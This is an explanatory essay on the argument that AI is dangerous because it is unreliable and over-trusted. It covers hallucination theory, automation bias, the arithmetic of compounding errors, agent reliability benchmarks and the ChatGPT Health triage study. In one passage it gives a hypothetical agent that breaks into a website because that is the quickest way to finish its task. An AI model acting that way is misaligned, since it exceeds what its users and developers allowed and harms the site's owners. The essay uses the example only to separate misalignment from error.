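# Unreliable AI and misplaced trust: the case that AI is dangerous because it fails and is believed

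## The claim that AI is dangerous because it is unreliable and trusted too much

Catastrophic-risk advocates fear that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could cause mass death or escape human control. Reliability critics think the main danger is more ordinary: AI systems make mistakes that nobody can foresee, and people still hand them consequential decisions in medicine, law, infrastructure and war. Much of the current dispute concerns large language models, programs that learn from huge bodies of text to predict what comes next. They underlie both chatbots, such as ChatGPT, and AI agents, which can also take actions through software tools.

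In its strongest form the reliability critics' case has four steps:

1. AI systems fail unpredictably.
2. Their fluency hides the failures.
3. People and institutions give them authority anyway.
4. The harm is therefore large and near.

### How the argument works

The claim that AI fails unpredictably is about reliability, which is how consistently a system is right across repeated tries, changed wording and unfamiliar cases, as distinct from its average score. Occasional mistakes are not enough to support the claim, since every machine and every professional makes them. But if a traveller asks a chatbot whether a train ticket is refundable, then asks again in other words and gets the opposite answer, the chatbot is unreliable, even if it would score 95% in an exam on ticket rules.

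A related weakness is brittleness, which means that a system fails sharply when a case differs slightly from those it handles well. For example, a driverless car can cope with highways but make bad decisions on a crowded city street in a snowstorm, and the driver may not learn this until they are driving in one.

Language models also hallucinate, which means they produce fluent text that is false or invented and present it as fact. For example, someone who asks for a good history of their town may get the title, author and year of a book that doesn't exist, described just as a real book would be. A clear, confident explanation is decent evidence that a person knows the subject, because people usually need that knowledge to produce one. Most readers judge language models the same way, although the evidence is much weaker there.

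Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and the most prolific of the reliability critics, calls this mistake the "gullibility gap". In *Forget the Robot Apocalypse, Focus on Building More Useful AI*, he described it to Violante as the habit of crediting a machine with intelligence from a tiny sample, such as a few minutes' conversation. This leads to overtrust, which means relying on a system more than its reliability in that task warrants. For example, drivers overtrust a car if they start reading messages after watching it steer itself along an empty highway for ten minutes.

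Organisations usually promise a human in the loop, meaning that a person must approve the machine's output before it takes effect, such as a bank clerk who has to click "approve" on every letter that a program drafts. The critics doubt that the clerk protects anyone, partly because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice without checking it independently, or to overlook errors because the machine didn't flag them. People show this bias when they send a letter with "form" in place of "from" because the spelling checker underlined nothing.

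The conclusion that large harm is near depends on an unstated assumption that errors will occur where they can do serious damage and that nobody will catch them in time. In Tech Policy Press' *Humanity's Big Bet on Artificial Intelligence*, Marcus illustrates how much the stakes matter. If Amazon recommends a book the buyer dislikes, the loss is about $20. If a program reads medical images well but cannot allow for dirt on a slide, the harm could be serious.

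An excerpt from a book by Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis, printed in The Economist's *Don’t trust AI until we build systems that earn trust*, applies engineering standards to AI. It says 90% accuracy is fine for tagging friends in holiday photos, but police searching surveillance footage for suspects need far better. Engineers also design with a safety margin. If a calculation suggests that a pedestrian detector would be good enough at 99.9999% correct, or one miss in a million, Marcus and Davis want its makers to aim for one in ten million. They add that an engine maker would never advertise an engine that works 95% of the time without saying at what temperatures, and they say AI makers cannot yet state such limits.

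The harm is supposed to be near because the systems are already in use and nothing new has to be invented. This separates the argument from fears about superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field.

### From "too stupid" to "too unreliable"

Pedro Domingos, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, gave the idea its best-known wording. UW CSE's *Pedro Domingos and Dan Weld on the future of Artificial Intelligence* (2015), posted on his department's news page on 30 April, reported an interview in the campus newspaper. Domingos said the trouble with machines was that "they're too stupid and they've already taken over the world", not that they were about to become too smart and take it over. He used the line again later that year in his popular book *The Master Algorithm*. The line is a joke, but it criticizes both the machines and how much people had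 let them decide.

Alan Bundy, a professor of automated reasoning at Edinburgh, argued in *Smart Machines are Not a Threat to Humanity* (2017) that any threat from AI comes "from machines that are too dumb". He rejected the idea that intelligence is a single scale, like IQ, on which machines are catching up with humans and will then overtake them. Deep Blue and AlphaGo beat world champions at chess and Go, but neither could move a piece on a physical board. He argued that people who see a machine win at Go compare it to human Go masters, assume it must be clever in other ways too, and so expect it to work outside the narrow area where it does.

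Bundy thought dumb machines endangered individuals, and could threaten humanity only if people let them launch weapons of mass destruction. His example was the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's 1983 plan for satellites that would detect Soviet missiles and destroy them with lasers within seconds, too fast for a human to approve. Early-warning systems had already mistaken a moonrise and a flock of geese for an attack, and people had stopped any retaliation. Bundy and other computer scientists argued that the new system would most likely raise a false alarm and start the war it was meant to prevent.

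Marcus and Davis (2019) made the case at book length in *Rebooting AI*. They feared less that machines would try to destroy us than that "our aspirations for AI will exceed our grasp" (quoted in PrometheusRoot's retrospective review, also titled *Rebooting AI*). Much of their evidence concerned what machines could not do. Robots struggled with doorknobs, and cars on "Autopilot" kept hitting parked emergency vehicles. In a passage reproduced in *Should we be worried about the prospect of AI superintelligence*, they compared worrying about superintelligence in such a world to worrying about traffic accidents in the fourteenth century, when better hygiene would have helped more.

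Such examples quickly go out of date. Language assistants in 2019 could not find a department store other than Macy's, but PrometheusRoot notes that current ones can.

Marcus had meanwhile shifted his emphasis to power. In March 2023, in *AI risk ≠ AGI risk*, he coined the term "MAI risk" for the risk from mediocre AI that is unreliable but widely deployed. He argued that power, which in practice often means access, matters most, because a single idiot with the nuclear codes could destroy the world. He pointed to Adept, a start-up that had just raised $350 million to let language models operate almost any software tool.

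The latest statement of this claim is Marcus (2026), *The Case for Boycotting Generative AI*, dated 9 September 2026. Marcus argues that the problem with present or near-future machines is that they are "too unreliable, and hence not worthy of our trust", and that people are rapidly giving them too much power, not that they are "too smart". He describes language models as often spectacularly correct but unpredictably prone to baffling errors. He thinks human extinction is unlikely but catastrophe is a real risk.

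Over eleven years, the slogan has shifted from a claim about ability, that AI is "too stupid", to a claim about consistency, that it is "too unreliable". Progress has weakened much of the evidence for the first claim, but even a very able system can be inconsistent. The second claim was already present in 2019, when Marcus told The Economist that current AI "simply isn't trustworthy enough" for critical uses, but it then came with a long list of things machines could not do, and now it has to stand mostly without that support.

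Two parts of the 2026 essay look weaker than the rest. The first is Marcus's proposal to make determinism the central aim, on the grounds that classical programs that always give the same output for the same input follow instructions consistently. But determinism only guarantees that a system will repeat its behavior, including its mistakes. The early-warning systems in Bundy's example were classical machinery, and running them again on the same moonrise would have produced the same false alarm.

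Marcus also treats AI that people cannot trust as the same thing as AI that they cannot "align" to human values. According to Axios' *Gary Marcus says LLMs are a "dress rehearsal" for AGI* (2025), he had already told an audience in December 2025 that language models cannot really be aligned. But an AI agent that misreads a file name and deletes the wrong folder has made an error. An agent that breaks into a website because that is the quickest way to finish its task shows misalignment, which means pursuing aims or using means that its developers and users did not intend. If "unreliable" covers both, almost any bad outcome confirms the theory. The argument is clearer and easier to test when it is mainly about error.

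### Who the reliability critics are

The critics come from several fields and disagree about where the fault lies. Marcus blames the technology. He argues that systems that learn statistical patterns have no dependable model of the world, so they fail in situations those patterns don't cover. His solution is a different kind of AI that combines learning with explicit knowledge and reasoning. In a video for Big Think, he called it risky and probably foolish to let "a glorified calculator" decide who goes to jail or gets a job.

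Specialists in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, attribute the danger to the combination of person and machine. Missy Cummings, an engineer and former US Navy fighter pilot who wants generative AI kept out of weapons control, has studied automation in aircraft and cars for many years. Marcus credits her with the advice that society should treat driverless cars as cautiously as a new drug until they mature. On 5 March 2026 the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society (HFES), a professional body with over 3,000 members, issued a statement on AI in defence, *The AI Danger In the Making*. It argues that AI is not ready for critical uses and makes the people overseeing it worse at their job. The statement draws on a 2021 review by the US National Academies, which found that people working with automation have a poor understanding of what the system is doing, lose track of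 the situation, lean towards the machine's suggestions and let their manual skills decay.

Better models may not solve the problem. If Marcus is right, a more dependable machine is safer. But on the human-factors account, people who supervise a machine that fails less often may also be less alert, and out of practice when it does fail. Whether the added reliability outweighs this loss of vigilance and skill will differ from one job to another.

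Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research organisation, comes from safety engineering and has led safety audits of AI systems. Safety engineers expect evidence that a system is safe before anyone relies on it. In remarks about military decision-making posted by the institute, Khlaaf calls language models highly inaccurate in safety-critical work that demands precision. She doubts human approval not only because of automation bias but also because even an alert, sceptical reviewer could not sift through thousands of data points to find out whether a model's conclusion was wrong.

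Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, focus on measurement and want developers to test reliability separately from average accuracy. HFES cites a 2026 paper on AI agents that they wrote with colleagues when it describes AI as unsafe for fully autonomous operation. They are also the least alarmed of the group. They have argued since 2025 that institutions in safety-critical fields adopt new technology slowly. If they are right, this undercuts the claim that people give AI systems authority despite their unreliability. A reader can therefore accept most of what they say about unreliable AI and still reject the conclusion that large harm is near.

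### High ability and what would refute the claim

In late 2026, the strongest public AI models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. AI has also solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics, and more than a billion people use it. Critics can therefore no longer defend their case by arguing that AI is stupid.

Two systems with the same high average accuracy can differ in how safely people can rely on them. Suppose each answers 950 of 1,000 questions correctly. The first makes all 50 of its errors on questions about Scottish property law. The second makes scattered errors, and misses a different 50 questions when the test is run again. Users of the first can send Scottish property questions to a solicitor and trust the rest, while users of the second have to check all 1,000 answers or accept that some are wrong. People also tend to trust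 a system more when its score improves, and to give it more authority as a result.

The same caution applies to AI's failures. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, a philosophical paper, rejects a single scale of intelligence, as Bundy does. It argues that excellent performance on one kind of task does not justify assumptions about others, and that odd errors alone do not show a lack of outstanding general intelligence. Neither a screenshot of a chatbot failing a child's riddle nor a brilliant proof is therefore good evidence for or against the critics' case.

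It would count against the claim if leading systems made serious errors no more often than the professionals whose work they do, even across repeated tries, reworded questions and unusual cases. Bundy's article suggests another possibility, that a system could still make mistakes but have a model of its own limits and reliably warn users when a case falls outside them. Its failures would then be predictable, contrary to the premise the argument starts from.

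Trials with people could refute a later step in the argument by showing appropriate reliance, meaning that users accept the machine's advice when it is right and reject it when it is wrong. Evidence that hospitals, courts and armies keep unproven systems out of roles where errors cause serious harm could do the same.

The record of actual harm is harder to interpret. Little harm after years of heavy use in critical roles would be strong evidence against the critics, but if institutions are still holding back from such use, the critics' claim hasn't been tested.

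Any such record also needs a comparison with what people did before. Evan Zimmerman, an investor who shares the worry about "dumb AI", points out in a guest post for VentureBeat that human error in police line-ups can reach 39%. Face-recognition software that is wrong less often than that could reduce wrongful arrests, even if its mistakes look bizarre, as long as the police don't start arresting many more people based only on its matches.

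## How small error rates and misplaced trust add up to serious harm

A tool that is usually right can still do a lot of damage if people use it often and rarely check it. One formula captures the reasoning:

expected harm = number of uses × error rate × share of errors nobody catches × harm per error

Two hypothetical tools draft replies to insurance customers. Tool A gets 10% of replies wrong. The staff know it is poor, so they use it only 1,000 times a month and catch 80% of its 100 errors, leaving 20 to reach customers. Tool B gets 2% wrong. The staff like it, so they use it 5,000 times a month and catch 20% of its 100 errors, leaving 80 to reach customers. If each error that reaches a customer costs $500 to put right, Tool B's errors cost $40,000 a month and Tool A's cost $10,000, even though Tool B is more accurate.

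Both tools make 100 errors, because B's heavier use cancels out its better accuracy. The difference in how many errors get through comes entirely from checking. If the staff caught 80% of B's errors, as they do with A's, only 20 would get through. Twenty would also get through if they checked B's work as little as before but used it only 1,250 times.

B is slightly safer per use, since 1.6% of its replies go out wrong, against 2% of A's. The comparison also ignores how the staff would otherwise answer the 4,000 extra questions. If they answer those by hand and get more than 1.5% wrong, the office with Tool A sends out more than 80 wrong replies in total, and B is the better choice.

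An average harm per error can also hide rare disasters. Suppose 79 of B's 80 errors cost $100 each, but the last one leads a customer to believe that a lapsed policy is still valid, and the customer's house burns down at a cost of $400,000. That single error accounts for 98% of the total cost. Halving the number of errors would barely reduce the total if that one remained.

### Why language models still make things up

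Some of the errors language models make are hallucinations. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), a paper mostly from OpenAI, traces these to two stages of training.

The first stage is pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. Models learn spelling well because its patterns recur everywhere, but birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can only get one right if its training text contains it. The model has also learned what a sentence about a birthday looks like, so it can fill in a plausible date when the real one is missing from that text.

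Kalai and colleagues make this precise by comparing writing with marking. Imagine a pile of statements, half of them valid and half random errors, that someone has to sort. Any language model can do the sorting if it marks as valid every statement to which it gives a probability above a certain threshold. They prove that

rate of false outputs ≥ 2 × rate of sorting mistakes − (number of valid answers ÷ number of possible errors) − calibration gap

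The calibration gap measures how far the model's probabilities depart from the frequencies in its training text, and ordinary pretraining pushes it towards zero. For birthdays the middle term is small too, because each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. So a model that can't distinguish true birthdays from false ones must generate false ones, even if its training text contained no errors.

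A further result gives a rough minimum for the error rate. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the pretrained model should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday questions. The number of facts that appear once indicates how many are missing altogether, much as a birdwatcher who has seen many species only once can expect to find others.

Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know", but the usual tests discourage this. Most give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". A guess with a 30% chance of being right therefore earns 0.3 points on average, compared with zero for admitting ignorance. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". They propose stating a penalty for errors in each question. If a wrong answer loses three points, guessing raises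 the expected score only when the model is more than 75% likely to be right.

In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, a later version published in Nature, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tried a simple safeguard on four leading models of the time, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered 4,326 factual questions twice and abstained if its two answers disagreed. The safeguard reduced errors but also lowered accuracy, so a developer who picked models by accuracy would have rejected it. Without the safeguard, when the question stated a penalty of three or nine points for a wrong answer, all four models scored below zero, which is worse than if they had answered "I don't know" every time.

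This is good evidence that accuracy scores penalize caution. It doesn't show how much of today's hallucination comes from those scores, or that developers would train models differently if the tests changed. Also, not every false answer is a guess. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out that models also reproduce common human misconceptions. If a model has learned a myth from thousands of web pages, it may assign the myth a high probability, and then a penalty for guessing won't help.

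In *Hallucination is Inevitable*, Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) make the stronger claim that nobody can ever eliminate hallucination. They count any mismatch between a model's output and the correct answer as a hallucination, and prove that no model can learn every function a computer could calculate. The idea is to list all possible models and define the correct answers so that the first model is wrong on one question, the second on another, and so on.

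The theorem has much less bearing on practice than its title suggests, because its definition counts "I don't know" as a hallucination whenever an answer exists. Kalai and colleagues point out that if only false statements count, a program can easily avoid all hallucinations by using a fixed list of answers and a calculator and replying "I don't know" to everything else, though it wouldn't be much use.

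In *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) accept that a model may fail on infinitely many inputs, but prove that the probability of meeting one can be made as small as desired, given enough good data and a suitable training method. For example, infinitely many questions are more than a million words long, but hardly anyone asks them. The theorem doesn't show that anyone can collect enough data. It does mean that when a chatbot invents a court case today, the cause is its data and training rather than a mathematical necessity.

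### Why checking may weaken as machines improve

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that designers automate a job because they think people do it badly, then ask those same people to watch the machine and take over when it fails. She was writing mainly about industrial plants and aircraft.

Bainbridge cites studies showing that even highly motivated people can't keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

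Taking over is harder still, because skills fade without use. An experienced operator who has spent years monitoring may be clumsy at the controls, yet usually has to step in when something unusual has gone wrong, which takes more skill than normal operation. Bainbridge also worried that the first automated plants relied on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation wouldn't have. She concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a human to step in, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

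In the formula, inattention raises the share of errors nobody catches, and lost skill raises the harm per error, because even someone who notices the problem may handle it badly.

Mica Endsley, a former chief scientist of the US Air Force, applied this to AI in *Ironies of artificial intelligence* (2023). She had already proposed an "automation conundrum", in which more reliable automation makes its overseers less likely to know what is going on and be able to take over. Chatbots add another problem, because their smooth prose can hide what people normally use to judge information: its source, its age and whether other evidence conflicts with it. People also tend to start from the machine's recommendation when they look for evidence, so their check isn't really independent.

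They also may not notice that their attention has slipped. Endsley cites a survey of Tesla drivers in which 46% thought Autopilot improved their awareness of the situation, while 45% reported becoming more complacent. Parts of her article are out of date, such as the claim that ChatGPT can only rephrase information it already holds. But the point about hidden cues still applies to better models, because they write their remaining errors just as fluently.

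Automation bias leads people to act on wrong advice and to miss problems the program doesn't mention, and these two mistakes need different checks. Suppose a lawyer asks a program to list the risky clauses in a 60-page lease. The program says the tenant can leave after two years, which is false, and the lawyer passes this on. Reading one clause would have prevented that mistake. The program also fails to list a clause on page 41 that makes the tenant pay for a new roof, and the lawyer never reads that page. A rule that staff must verify everything the AI tells them would not catch this omission. To catch it, the lawyer would have to read the whole lease, which is the work the program was supposed to save.

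Poor checking is not inevitable. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the experiments and found that complacency arises when other tasks compete for the operator's attention. A clerk may check drafts well when that is the only task, but badly while also answering the phone. Handing control back to the operator now and then also helps, according to *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation*.

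The harm from inattention is also limited, because people can't miss more than 100% of a tool's errors. Tool A, with careful checking, let through two errors per 100 uses, so any tool that errs in fewer than 2% of uses will let through fewer even if nobody checks it. Better accuracy can therefore more than make up for worse checking. The harm from lost skill has no such limit. Endsley cites the "lumberjack effect", psychologist Chris Wickens's term for how automation improves routine performance but can make the rare failures more catastrophic.

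### Errors over many steps

An AI agent may take 100 actions to finish one job. If each action succeeds 99% of the time and any failure ruins the job, the chance of finishing is 0.99^100, or about 37%. At 99.9% per action, the chance is about 90%.

This calculation assumes that failures are independent and permanent, but often they are neither. An agent that writes a faulty line of code may see a test fail and rewrite the line. An agent that succeeds in 99% of its actions and repairs nine in ten of its errors finishes 90% of its 100-action jobs, as many as an agent that succeeds in 99.9% of its actions and repairs none. If it repairs half its errors, it finishes 61%. Errors may also cluster. If one job in ten contains ten errors and the other nine contain none, the average is still one error per 100 actions, but 90% of the jobs succeed.

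In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) still listed "recovering from basic errors in longer workflows" among the things leading systems struggled with. By the end of the year, the best models often finished work that would take a skilled programmer a day. If that work takes 1,000 actions, an agent that made an error it didn't repair in one of every 1,000 actions, on average, would finish only 37% of the time. Agents that do better must make very few errors or repair most of them.

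An agent can repair a failed step only if there is some sign that it failed, and software provides many such signs. But if an agent books a conference hall for the wrong year, it gets an ordinary confirmation email, and then it books the caterers and flights for the wrong year too. Some actions also can't be undone, such as sending a confidential file to a stranger. The 37% figure is therefore too pessimistic for programming with good tests, but it may be about right for long jobs where nothing reveals the mistakes.

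### When everyone gets the same error

People who work separately mostly make different mistakes. If they all consult one model, they may all make the same mistake.

Suppose that 1,000 benefit offices have to apply a new rule, and each has a 1% chance of misreading it. If they err independently, about ten offices get it wrong. If they all rely on one model that has a 1% chance of misreading the rule, there is a 99% chance that no office gets it wrong and a 1% chance that all 1,000 do. The expected number of mistaken offices is ten either way, so the formula gives the same expected harm unless harm per error changes. It probably rises when every office makes the same mistake, because an appeals tribunal can cope with claimants from ten offices but not from 1,000.

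A second opinion is also less useful when it comes from the same model. If two independent reviewers each miss 5% of problems, they both miss only 0.25%. If the second reviewer is the same model as the first, it could miss mostly the same problems, and the figure could be close to 5%.

Comparing answers from different companies' models catches some errors but not others. Kalai and colleagues asked ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Llama for the title of Kalai's dissertation and got three different false titles, so anyone comparing them would have seen that something was wrong. But when they asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", models from three companies all failed. One likely reason is that language models all take in text as chunks of several letters. A newer model, DeepSeek-R1, spelled out the word and counted correctly.

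*When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (Okumura, 2026) found a shared lapse that matters more to businesses. Okumura gave four models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google six scenarios about companies adopting AI. In each, two things went together but the data couldn't show that one caused the other. The models declined to claim a cause in 92% to 100% of responses when asked for academic scrutiny, but in only 7% to 18% when asked for practical advice. A manager who sought a second opinion from a rival AI company's model would probably have got the same overconfident advice.

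Okumura then asked the models to reconsider "from the perspective of causal relationships", and between 71% and 100% of the responses became cautious again. The models could evidently identify the problem but usually didn't mention it, so in real use the manager would have to know to ask. Six scenarios on one theme are a narrow basis for general conclusions.

Shared errors do have one advantage. Once the developer learns that the model misreads the benefit rule, one correction fixes it in all 1,000 offices. If ten offices had each misread the rule on their own, somebody would have to find and correct each mistake.

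### The cost of distrusting a machine that is right

People also cause harm when they reject correct advice. Parasuraman and Riley, in *Humans and Automation*, call over-reliance on machines "misuse" and under-reliance "disuse". Bainbridge knew of a plant where the night shift switched the process to manual control unless managers were present. She also cites a study in which a computer aid made performance worse because the operators still made the decisions themselves, and checking the computer added to their work. She opposed using artificial failures to keep operators alert because the operators would stop trusting the system.

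Distrusting a tool can lead to more mistakes than relying on it. Suppose an inspector working alone misjudges 150 of 1,000 welds and a tool misjudges 50, including 10 that the inspector also gets wrong. They disagree on 180 welds, and the tool is right on 140 of those and the inspector on 40.

| What the inspector does | Welds misjudged |
|---|---|
| Ignores the tool | 150 |
| Picks at random when they disagree | 100 |
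| Always accepts the tool's answer | 50 |
| Picks the right answer whenever they disagree | 10 |

An inspector who can't tell when the tool is wrong does more harm by overruling it at random than by always accepting its answer. To improve on the tool alone, the inspector has to be right in more than 78% of the disagreements, and having a person review the tool's answers doesn't guarantee that.

The table counts all errors equally, which may understate the value of the inspector's judgment. If one of the 40 welds that only the tool misjudges is cracked and holds up a bridge, always accepting the tool could be the worst of the four policies. A general warning not to trust AI pushes inspectors towards 150 errors. If the maker can tell them which kinds of weld the tool gets wrong, they might get close to ten.

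## What tests of AI systems on their own show about reliability

The maker of an AI tool that checks welds can tell inspectors which welds it gets wrong only if somebody has tested the tool and recorded more than an overall score. In a test without users, researchers can give an AI system the same task many times, change one detail and compare the answers. This shows how often the system is wrong, whether its errors follow a pattern and whether it signals doubt when it is wrong. It can't show how many errors a person would have caught.

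Repeating the test can also distinguish a system that always fails on the same tasks from one that fails at random, even if their average scores match. If the test has 100 refund requests and is run five times, an agent that can handle 80 of them will complete those same 80 in every run, while an agent with an 80% chance on each request will complete only about 33 of the 100 all five times.

### Agents have gained more in accuracy than in reliability

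Developers usually report only the average score. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, borrowed a fuller definition of reliability from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. It has four parts, which they split into twelve measures:

- Consistency: repeating a task gives the same result, by similar steps and at similar cost.
- Robustness: the agent still succeeds when someone rewords the instructions, a tool fails or data arrive in a new format.
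- Predictability: the agent's stated confidence is a good guide to whether it succeeded.
- Safety: the agent rarely breaks rules, and does little damage when it does.

The researchers tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on two sets of tasks. One set, called GAIA, had 165 open-ended tasks such as browsing the web and handling files. The other, from τ-bench, had 26 simulated requests to an airline's customer service. Each agent did every task five times. The researchers also reworded the instructions, made tools fail, changed data formats, and asked the agents how confident they were in their results.

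Reliability rose much less than accuracy. In Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the least accurate agent completed 17% of tasks and scored 0.69 out of 1 for reliability, while the most accurate completed 80% and scored 0.85. Over time, reliability improved moderately in customer service and very little on the open-ended tasks, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors.

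Most agents handled tool failures well, but some did noticeably worse when the same instructions were reworded. Newer agents estimated their overall success rate more accurately, but on the open-ended tasks they were no better at identifying which results were wrong. For example, if an agent reports 80% confidence in every answer and gets 80% right, its confidence is accurate on average but doesn't help the user find the wrong answers.

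The reliability score is easy to misread because an agent can score well by failing consistently. If an agent succeeds on a share p of its attempts at a task, its consistency of outcome is (2p − 1)². An agent that wrongly refuses a refund five times out of five scores 1, while one that correctly grants it four times out of five scores 0.36. Most customers would prefer the second. One agent in the tracker completed 28% of tasks and another 80%, yet their overall consistency scores were 0.76 and 0.77. Rabanser and colleagues designed the score this way to separate how agents fail from how often they fail, but it means the score can stay flat while the number of failures falls sharply.

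The February draft also understated how consistent agents were, because an error in its formula gave a score of zero to any task whose five results weren't all the same. The main finding stayed the same after the final version corrected this error and closed loopholes that had let agents find the GAIA answers, some of them online.

In *New Paper*, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that a straight-line projection of their data would bring agents to perfect reliability in three years. They don't expect this to happen, because they think getting from 99% to 99.9% will be about as hard as getting from 90% to 99%. They also accept that unpredictable errors would stop mattering if they became rare enough, which for unsupervised, high-stakes work they take to mean 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy. That range is a judgment, not a finding, and the right figure must depend on how much harm an error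 would do.

### Easy questions, sixteen times over

To test more recent models, Google researchers wrote 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026, *Humanity's First Exam*). The questions come in 136 groups of four, and all four need the same skill. Each of 18 models answered every question six times. The researchers used these answers to estimate how often a model would get all 16 answers right if it answered each question in a group four times.

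The five best models got 96% to 98% of single answers right. On the stricter measure they averaged 86%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%.

Scores were bound to drop somewhat when models had to answer the same question correctly several times. A model that is right 97% of the time, with errors falling at random, would get 16 answers in a row right only 61% of the time. The top models did much better than that because their errors were concentrated on particular questions. GPT-6.2 Astra, the best of them, was right 97.8% of the time on one try and 97.5% when it had to answer the same question correctly four times. When it missed a question, it almost always missed it on every try.

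That model's remaining problem is therefore brittleness rather than random variation. Among the top 12 models, most of the groups with any errors had only one question that caused them, and the models got the other three right on every try. A user who had seen those three answers would have no reason to doubt the fourth. Asking again wouldn't help if the model fails that question every time, and asking another company's model might not help either, since in one group 15 of the 18 models made errors on the same question.

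Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model had failed, so the 86% doesn't show how often models fail at everyday questions. However, they didn't choose the questions to be hard for the newest models, since 16 of the 18 models came out after they had finished collecting.

It also doesn't show that people are more consistent, because the researchers didn't test whether people could get 16 right in a row. On one try, people working with pen and paper got 90.8% right, which is worse than the best models, even though the researchers had removed questions that fewer than three of four people solved.

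### The dispute over ChatGPT Health

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, on 7 January 2026. Two days later Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, a group of doctors and researchers mostly at Mount Sinai in New York, began testing it. For *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026), they wrote 60 short cases. Half gave only symptoms and history, and half added findings such as blood test results.

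Each vignette had 16 versions, which varied the patient's race and sex, whether family or friends played down the symptoms, and whether something like lack of insurance made care hard to get. The chatbot had to pick one of four letters, from A (stay at home) to D (go to the emergency department now).

The system judged 52% of emergencies to be less urgent than they were, each time advising the patient to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. It also recommended a doctor's visit to 65% of the patients who could safely have stayed at home.

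The 52% figure made headlines, but it rests on very few cases. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, point out that it represents 33 errors in 64 responses, all from four vignettes about two illnesses, a worsening asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood). Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors.

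One reviewer worried about the small number of emergencies, according to the peer review file that Ramaswamy and colleagues published. The team then added four textbook emergencies: stroke, meningitis, a severe allergic reaction and a torn aorta. ChatGPT Health sent all 128 of these cases to the emergency department. Across all six illnesses, it missed 33 of 192 cases, or 17%, compared with 52% for the original two. Both rates depend on which illnesses the researchers picked, so neither is an estimate of how often it misses real emergencies.

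Fraile Navarro and colleagues then gave the vignettes to six other models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They couldn't test ChatGPT Health, which wasn't available in their region. They first used the original prompt word for word. They also rewrote the cases in words a patient might use and let the models answer in prose, which two AI judges converted into letter answers. The table counts the responses that did not send the patient to the emergency department.

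| Case | ChatGPT Health, original prompt | Six other models, original prompt | Six other models, prose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asthma, with test results | 13 of 16 | 0 of 12 | 4 or 5 of 12 |
| Asthma, symptoms only | 15 of 16 | 8 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Ketoacidosis, with test results | 5 of 16 | 0 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| Ketoacidosis, symptoms only | 0 of 16 | 0 of 12 | 6 or 9 of 12 |
| All four | 33 of 64 (52%) | 8 of 48 (17%) | 22 or 26 of 48 (50% on average) |

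Where the table gives two numbers, the judges disagreed. Many of the prose answers they scored as under-triage advised the patient to be seen the same day, and to go to the emergency department if, for example, a glucose reading was high. The closest lettered option was C, "within 24–48 hours". When the models had to answer the same patient-style messages with a single letter, they under-triaged only 21% of them.

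Answering in prose can also make models look better. In an earlier experiment with a different asthma case, three models recommended emergency care in 25 of 25 prose answers, but in no more than 6 of 25 when they had to pick a letter. Fraile Navarro and colleagues first concluded from such results that natural conversation restores performance, but have since withdrawn that as a general claim. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) makes the wider point that conclusions about AI agents vary with the sample of tasks, their difficulty and the judge.

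The format can't explain everything, though, because the other six models chose the emergency department every time when given the same prompt and the same asthma test results, and ChatGPT Health usually didn't. One possible reason is model size. Ramaswamy and colleagues say in their supplement that ChatGPT Health was running on gpt-5-mini, one of OpenAI's smaller models.

The comparison isn't exact, because the other models were tested on only the plainest of the 16 versions of each vignette. On those versions, ChatGPT Health missed 25% of emergencies, which is a fairer figure than 52% to compare with the others' 17%. Over all 60 vignettes in their plainest version, it scored 80.0% and the others 81.8%, so the averages don't show the difference on asthma.

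The symptoms-only asthma case is weaker evidence against ChatGPT Health because most of the other models' answers fell short too. Ramaswamy and colleagues had three physicians set the correct answers from clinical guidelines. But a doctor who reviewed responses for Fraile Navarro and colleagues doubted that a patient who could speak in full sentences needed to go to the emergency department immediately, so some of the measured error may be disagreement between doctors.

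The evidence of inconsistency is stronger than the evidence for the 52% figure. ChatGPT Health sent the ketoacidosis patient to the emergency department in 11 of the 16 versions of the case, even though the blood results were identical in all of them. Fraile Navarro and colleagues ran all 16 versions of the symptoms-only cases on two other models. GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care every time, but Claude Opus did so in 7 of 16 versions for asthma and 9 of 16 for ketoacidosis. Claude Opus's advice varied most when the message included a remark playing down the symptoms.

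The replication also does not address what may be the most troubling result. When a 27-year-old wrote of thinking about taking a lot of pills, ChatGPT Health showed a banner with a crisis line in all 16 versions. When the same message included normal blood results, which are no reason to withhold a crisis line, it showed the banner in none.

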